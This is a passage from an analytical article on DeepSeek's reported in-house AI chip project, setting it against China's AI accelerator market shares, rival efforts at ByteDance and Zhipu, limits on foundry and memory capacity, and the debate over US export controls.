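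The plan also weakens the objection that DeepSeek is too small to justify a chip. In the earlier example, DeepSeek would break even at about 57,000 chips if its design matched the alternative and at 100,000 if it was 20% slower. If DeepSeek fills a data centre with 160,000 inference cards, it could use that many of its own chips, provided it found a foundry to make them.

DeepSeek's next purchases and public code would help show whether it plans to buy chips or build its own. A long-term contract for Huawei's later generations, with guaranteed deliveries, would suggest that it had settled on buying. Reserving wafers or memory in its own name, or licensing the circuit blocks needed for a processor, would be strong evidence that it was building a chip, because a company that only buys Huawei's chips doesn't need them. If the public code added support for another company's accelerator, that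 would suggest DeepSeek was looking for more suppliers. Support for a chip that nobody sells would suggest an in-house design. The clearest sign that DeepSeek wanted its own chip would be if it paid for a tape-out even though Huawei had delivered the 160,000 cards on time.

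## What the project means for China's move off Nvidia

DeepSeek's chip would enter a market where Nvidia is still the largest single supplier, although Chinese companies together now ship more accelerators than Nvidia. In its July article on the chip, Reuters put Huawei's share of a $50 billion market at around half. Huawei's share is much lower when measured by shipments.

### Who supplies China's AI chips

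The $50 billion figure probably comes from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Ifeng Technology's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026) cites his complaint that US export controls had forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a Chinese market of that size. A large number helped his case because he was describing business his company had lost.

The claim that Huawei has half of China's AI chip market may come from either of two sources. The brokerage Bernstein forecast that Huawei would take roughly 50% of the market in 2026, AMD 12% and Nvidia 8%, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). The research firm IDC counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, of which Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million, including 812,000 from Huawei, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026). Huawei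 therefore supplied half of the Chinese cards but only a fifth of the total.

TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports IDC's count for the first half of 2026. IDC gave only percentages for the smaller suppliers, so their 2026 shipments in the table are estimates based on a total of about 2 million cards.

| Supplier | Cards, 2025 | Share | Cards, first half of 2026 | Share |
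|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | 2% | about 60,000 | 3% |

The five Chinese companies in the table together hold 47% of the 2026 market. AMD and smaller, mostly Chinese suppliers account for the remaining 19%. If AMD kept the 4% it had in 2025, the Chinese share was about 62%. Li (2026) also puts it above half in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

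IDC's data give only limited support to Reuters' report that Huawei's hold on the market was weakening as Alibaba and Baidu gained share. Huawei's share of all cards rose by eight points, while Alibaba's barely moved and Baidu's rose by one. Huawei's share of cards from Chinese companies may have fallen from 49% to about 45%, on the same assumption about AMD, but Chinese companies took most of their added share from Nvidia.

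IDC's 34% figure for Nvidia is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own accounts. The company reported almost no H20 sales to China in late 2025, and deliveries of licensed H200s were still negligible in July 2026, yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia cards in the six months between. IDC did not specify which products it counted, or whether they included the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. The total could contain weaker cards that need no licence, stock that server makers already held, and smuggled chips. The mix matters because a B300 and a modest card for small jobs each count as one unit. Bernstein forecast 8%, but if it measured sales by value, the two firms may disagree less than their figures suggest.

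### Other developers that want their own chips

Alibaba and Baidu already sell accelerators in quantity through their subsidiaries, T-Head and Kunlunxin. DeepSeek is more like ByteDance and Zhipu, which do not.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is much further along than DeepSeek. It began building an AI chip team in 2019 and modelled its accelerator on Google's TPU, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet LatePost. The chip reached tape-out in 2026, but its performance disappointed the company, and the team is now working on a successor. Shi Yunfeng, who leads the team, has resigned. ByteDance took about seven years to produce this first chip, despite having far more money than DeepSeek and an enormous demand for inference.

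ByteDance's other hardware plans are less ambitious. Chen (2026) reports in *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* that the company is developing a general-purpose server processor (CPU) with Qualcomm, an American chip designer that is also helping it secure foundry capacity. A CPU runs the ordinary software around an accelerator, so it does not replace Nvidia's GPUs. ByteDance could not easily get an AI chip through the same arrangement, because an accelerator above the US performance limits would need an export licence no matter who designed it.

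ByteDance also reportedly plans to order at least 50,000 inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller supplier in Shanghai, according to Chen (2026), in *ByteDance's reported AI chip orders mark breakthrough for Chinese GPU maker*. Iluvatar shipped about 50,000 cards in 2025, 3% of the total from Chinese suppliers, so this order alone would match its shipments for that year. A large customer can evidently add a new supplier without designing its own chip.

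Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, was less far along than DeepSeek when both stories appeared on 7 July. The Information reported that Zhipu had made initial enquiries with Chinese design companies about a chip tailored to its GLM models. Zhipu had not chosen a partner, and Ifeng Technology says the project would take at least two years. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal*'s *智譜傳考慮自研晶片 應對GLM模型需求激增* adds that Zhipu might use a Chinese foundry and had not decided whether to go ahead. No decision appears to have become public since.

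Zhipu's motive is clearer than DeepSeek's. Demand for its models had grown rapidly, with daily token use on Vercel, a platform for web developers, rising 27-fold at one point, and the company had trouble adapting its software to Huawei's chips. It is already moving off Nvidia without waiting for a chip of its own. Two weeks after the report, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *China's Z.ai reportedly powers up 1GW data center* that the company had completed a giant data center that runs only on Chinese chips.

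### More designers and the same factories

Li (2026) argues in *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* that the developers' move into chip design could reshape the Chinese market, as inference demand grows and Huawei struggles with capacity and software. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst quoted by Chen, thinks the leading developers now see chips as an extension of their models, no longer just something to buy. Tingtong Tech expects DeepSeek to add a strong competitor.

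Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments in the first half of 2026, so the market can support more than one supplier. Customers have also become more willing to move off CUDA. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), an article on a small technology site, cites an IDC count of 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators, about half of all accelerators shipped. Each developer that moves its models to such chips makes the next unfamiliar chip a little easier to adopt.

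But designing a chip does not add factory capacity, which Liang told investors in May was the only remaining bottleneck. Huawei also appears to be short of capacity. Subtracting the 300,000 to 400,000 cards it shipped in the first half of 2025 from its total for the year leaves roughly 410,000 to 510,000 for the second half. The 572,000 cards it shipped in early 2026 were only 12% to 39% more than that. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, said in June that demand still exceeded supply, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), an Associated Press story. Since shipments rose only modestly while customers were waiting, Huawei is probably making nearly all the cards it can.

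A better design could still get more out of each wafer. Suppose DeepSeek's chip produced 30% more tokens per wafer than Huawei's, which would be a considerable achievement for a first attempt. If Goldman Sachs is right that China's supply of advanced wafers will grow by 46% a year, that growth would provide the same increase in about eight months. It would also help everyone, while the gain from DeepSeek's design would apply only to the wafers DeepSeek received.

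Changing the model may be a quicker way to get more from scarce chips. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released a model called M4 around the start of December that runs on Huawei's 950DT and T-Head's Zhenwu M890. According to Yicai, MiniMax cut the KV cache per token to a quarter of its previous model's and moved most of the cache to solid-state drives. MiniMax says this raised throughput 4.48-fold in prefill and eightfold in decode. These are the company's own best figures and may be optimistic, but even a fraction of that improvement would exceed what a custom chip could plausibly add, and MiniMax didn't have to wait for a foundry to make a new chip.

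A DeepSeek chip could raise China's total output of AI accelerators only if Huawei has processor capacity it cannot use for lack of HBM. A chip built around ordinary LPDDR5X memory could then turn some of that capacity into working accelerators. This depends on memory being scarcer than wafers, but SMIC's Zhao Haijun expects nearly the opposite by 2028.

### Whether Huawei loses more than Nvidia

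The headline of TechNews' *DeepSeek 進行自研晶片計畫，預估衝擊華為比輝達更嚴重* (2026) predicts that DeepSeek's chip would hurt Huawei more than Nvidia. This is almost certainly right about sales in China, because Nvidia has so little left to lose there. Every chip DeepSeek made for itself would most likely replace a Huawei card.

Nvidia's shares fell about 1.6% before the market opened on the day of the Reuters report, and Tingtong Tech thinks Nvidia was the first to be hurt by the news. The fall is poor evidence of lasting harm. Chip shares were already under pressure that morning after Samsung's results failed to reassure investors, and one company's early-stage project for its own data centres could hardly have changed Nvidia's prospects much.

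Huawei could lose orders the size of DeepSeek's planned purchase of 160,000 950DTs, which equals 28% of the cards Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. But while other customers are waiting, Huawei can sell them any card that DeepSeek does not take, so losing such an order would do it little harm. It would hurt Huawei more if SMIC gave DeepSeek wafer capacity that Huawei would otherwise have used, because Huawei would then have fewer cards to sell. Huawei would feel the loss of customers only once supply had caught up with demand, which Goldman Sachs does not expect to happen by 2035.

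Engineers are scarce as well. Tingtong Tech writes that Cambricon, Hygon, Biren and others had already recruited from the same pool of chip designers several times before DeepSeek started hiring. Each new programme needs its own architects and verification engineers, many of whom would otherwise be improving a chip that already sells.

The division also means that a Chinese developer that wants a choice of suppliers has to write software for several platforms, while Nvidia's customers write for one. TileLang reduces this extra work but doesn't eliminate it. So far, DeepSeek has added to Huawei's advantage by publishing its Ascend code. The prospect of DeepSeek's engineers shifting their attention to another chip is a bigger threat to Huawei than the lost orders.

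### If Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips again

Liang reportedly told the investors in May that China's move to its own chips depended on Nvidia's absence and would be hard if Nvidia's products were still on sale. According to Huxiu's summary of the transcript, he called the present situation a historic opportunity for Chinese chips. His remark about Nvidia carries some weight because it ran against his interest. He was asking for money to buy computing power, much of it from Huawei, while admitting that customers would not choose Huawei's chips on merit.

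Later sales largely support his view. After Beijing began granting import licences in August, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to Chinese customers in one quarter, even though the design dated from 2022 and Huawei's 950 series was already on the market. Analysts cited by ABC News say the 950 is roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. Buyers still wanted the H200, perhaps because their software already ran on it or they could not get enough of Huawei's cards.

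Cheaper access to Nvidia's chips would also weaken the case for DeepSeek's own chip. By DeepSeek's figures, one Nvidia GPU, apparently a B200 or GB200, earns as much as 2.7 of Huawei's 950DTs. If DeepSeek's chip only matched the 950DT and cost $8,000 to make, as in the earlier example, and Washington let Nvidia sell the B200 in China for $30,000, each custom chip would replace about $11,100 worth of B200 and save $3,100. With a fixed cost of $400 million, DeepSeek would need nearly 130,000 chips to break even, compared with 57,000 in the example where the alternative was an equally fast chip at $15,000. If the B200 cost less than $21,600, the project would never break even. Counting servers and electricity would make the result worse.

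Nvidia's absence is no longer only an American decision, however. Beijing refuses imports and has other ways to protect demand for Chinese chips. Khaleej Times reports that many of the computing centres local governments built in 2025 came with an implicit instruction to buy Chinese. State companies have since placed large orders. In November China Mobile, a state telecoms operator, opened a tender for systems containing 52,160 accelerator cards, about two and a half times as many as in its first batch. China Telecom invited bids for 5,248 AI servers and related equipment at up to 25.8 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion). Yicai treats both tenders as a sign of growing demand for Chinese hardware.

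The longer Nvidia stays out of the Chinese market, the less its return would matter. Most of the work of leaving CUDA is rewriting and tuning code, which only has to be done once, and DeepSeek has now done much of it for Huawei's Ascend chips. If Nvidia returned, DeepSeek would still want its faster chips, but it could buy them as a supplement and keep its Huawei systems running, an option it didn't have in 2024.

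### Training

An inference chip would not directly reduce Chinese developers' dependence on Nvidia for frontier training, where they still rely on it most. According to Li's July headline, Nvidia dominates that work even as Chinese suppliers pass half of the market, so the shipment shares overstate how far the move off Nvidia has gone.

Chinese companies have made some progress in training models on Chinese chips. Zhipu released an image-generation model in January 2026 that was trained entirely on Huawei chips. ByteDance said in December that it had completed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its Seed-OSS series on Chinese chips. It described this as experience for larger runs on the next generation of hardware, which suggests it does not yet train its biggest models that way. The brokerage CITIC Securities expects Chinese chips to meet the needs of more large models in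 2027, for both training and inference, though it says they still trail the best foreign hardware.

DeepSeek's chip could help indirectly by taking over inference from chips that can also train models. In May DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s. If half of that capacity was serving users, a custom chip could free the equivalent of 10,000 H100s for training. That is about five times the cluster that trained V3, but only 8% of the 50,000 GB300s (equal to about 125,000 H100s) that Liang thought a model as large as the biggest American ones would need. The Huawei cards already in service can free the same chips sooner.

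The Ulanqab order would provide a larger reserve of cards for training. Liang estimated that training a model on the American scale would take 200,000 Ascend 950s, and DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 there for inference. The 950DT can also train models, so moving all of the inference to a custom chip would free 80% of the number he estimated. But if the chip arrived in late 2029, DeepSeek would soon be replacing those cards anyway, and the biggest American models would be well beyond the size he had in mind.

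Training also involves more inference than it used to. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers to each problem, which is ordinary inference, and is then trained to favour the good ones. Developers also use models to produce synthetic text for pre-training. In an account of ByteDance's plans, Yicai reports that leading foreign laboratories may use nearly 200 trillion tokens of training data, at least half of it synthetic, and that producing 100 trillion usable tokens may mean generating about 1,000 trillion. At the 8,400 tokens per second that a 950DT reaches with 64 users, generating that many would occupy about 3,800 cards for a year. A cheap inference chip could do this work well, although updating the model's parameters would still require other chips. The division between training and inference is therefore less of a barrier than Reuters' description of the project implies.

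### The dispute over export controls

Americans disagree about whether the controls hold back Chinese AI or mainly help Chinese chip companies. Huang made the best-known case against them. In an interview quoted by ABC News, he said Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls shut it out. Huang had an obvious commercial interest, but IDC separately put Nvidia's share at 34% in early 2026, and Huawei's shipments had risen by more than 40% in a year. Antonia Hmaidi of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, agrees that Nvidia has lost significant ground to Huawei. He Hui, who directs semiconductor research at the consultancy Omdia, says China now believes it can supply itself.

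Liang's remarks help supporters of the controls. According to the transcript, he named computing power as the main gap between Chinese and American developers and put DeepSeek's stock about an order of magnitude below the leading American level. Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output and the chip shortage that limited V4-Pro also support their case. People also keep getting caught smuggling Nvidia's chips into China, a risk few would take if local products were good enough.

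Much of this evidence is compatible because the two sides are often talking about different controls. Limits on chip sales send customers to Huawei, while those on lithography machines and HBM restrict how many chips Huawei can make for them. As long as demand exceeds what Chinese factories can produce, more Nvidia sales would mostly add to China's computing power and take few orders from Huawei. Huang's argument is therefore weaker for the next few years than for the longer run, when Chinese output may be large enough for lost customers to matter.

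Chinese companies were already designing AI chips when Washington restricted AI chip sales to the whole country in October 2022. Huawei launched Ascend and Alibaba formed T-Head in 2018, and ByteDance started its team in 2019. Some of them might have grown without the controls, but the controls gave them customers who had to make the chips work. DeepSeek is the clearest example. It was content to train on Nvidia's hardware for as long as it could, and it wrote production software for Ascend only after it could no longer count on being able to order Nvidia's chips. If the H20 restriction of April 2025 prompted DeepSeek's chip project, the US government pushed the company into chip design. The US foundry rule of November 2026 has since made the chip considerably harder to manufacture.
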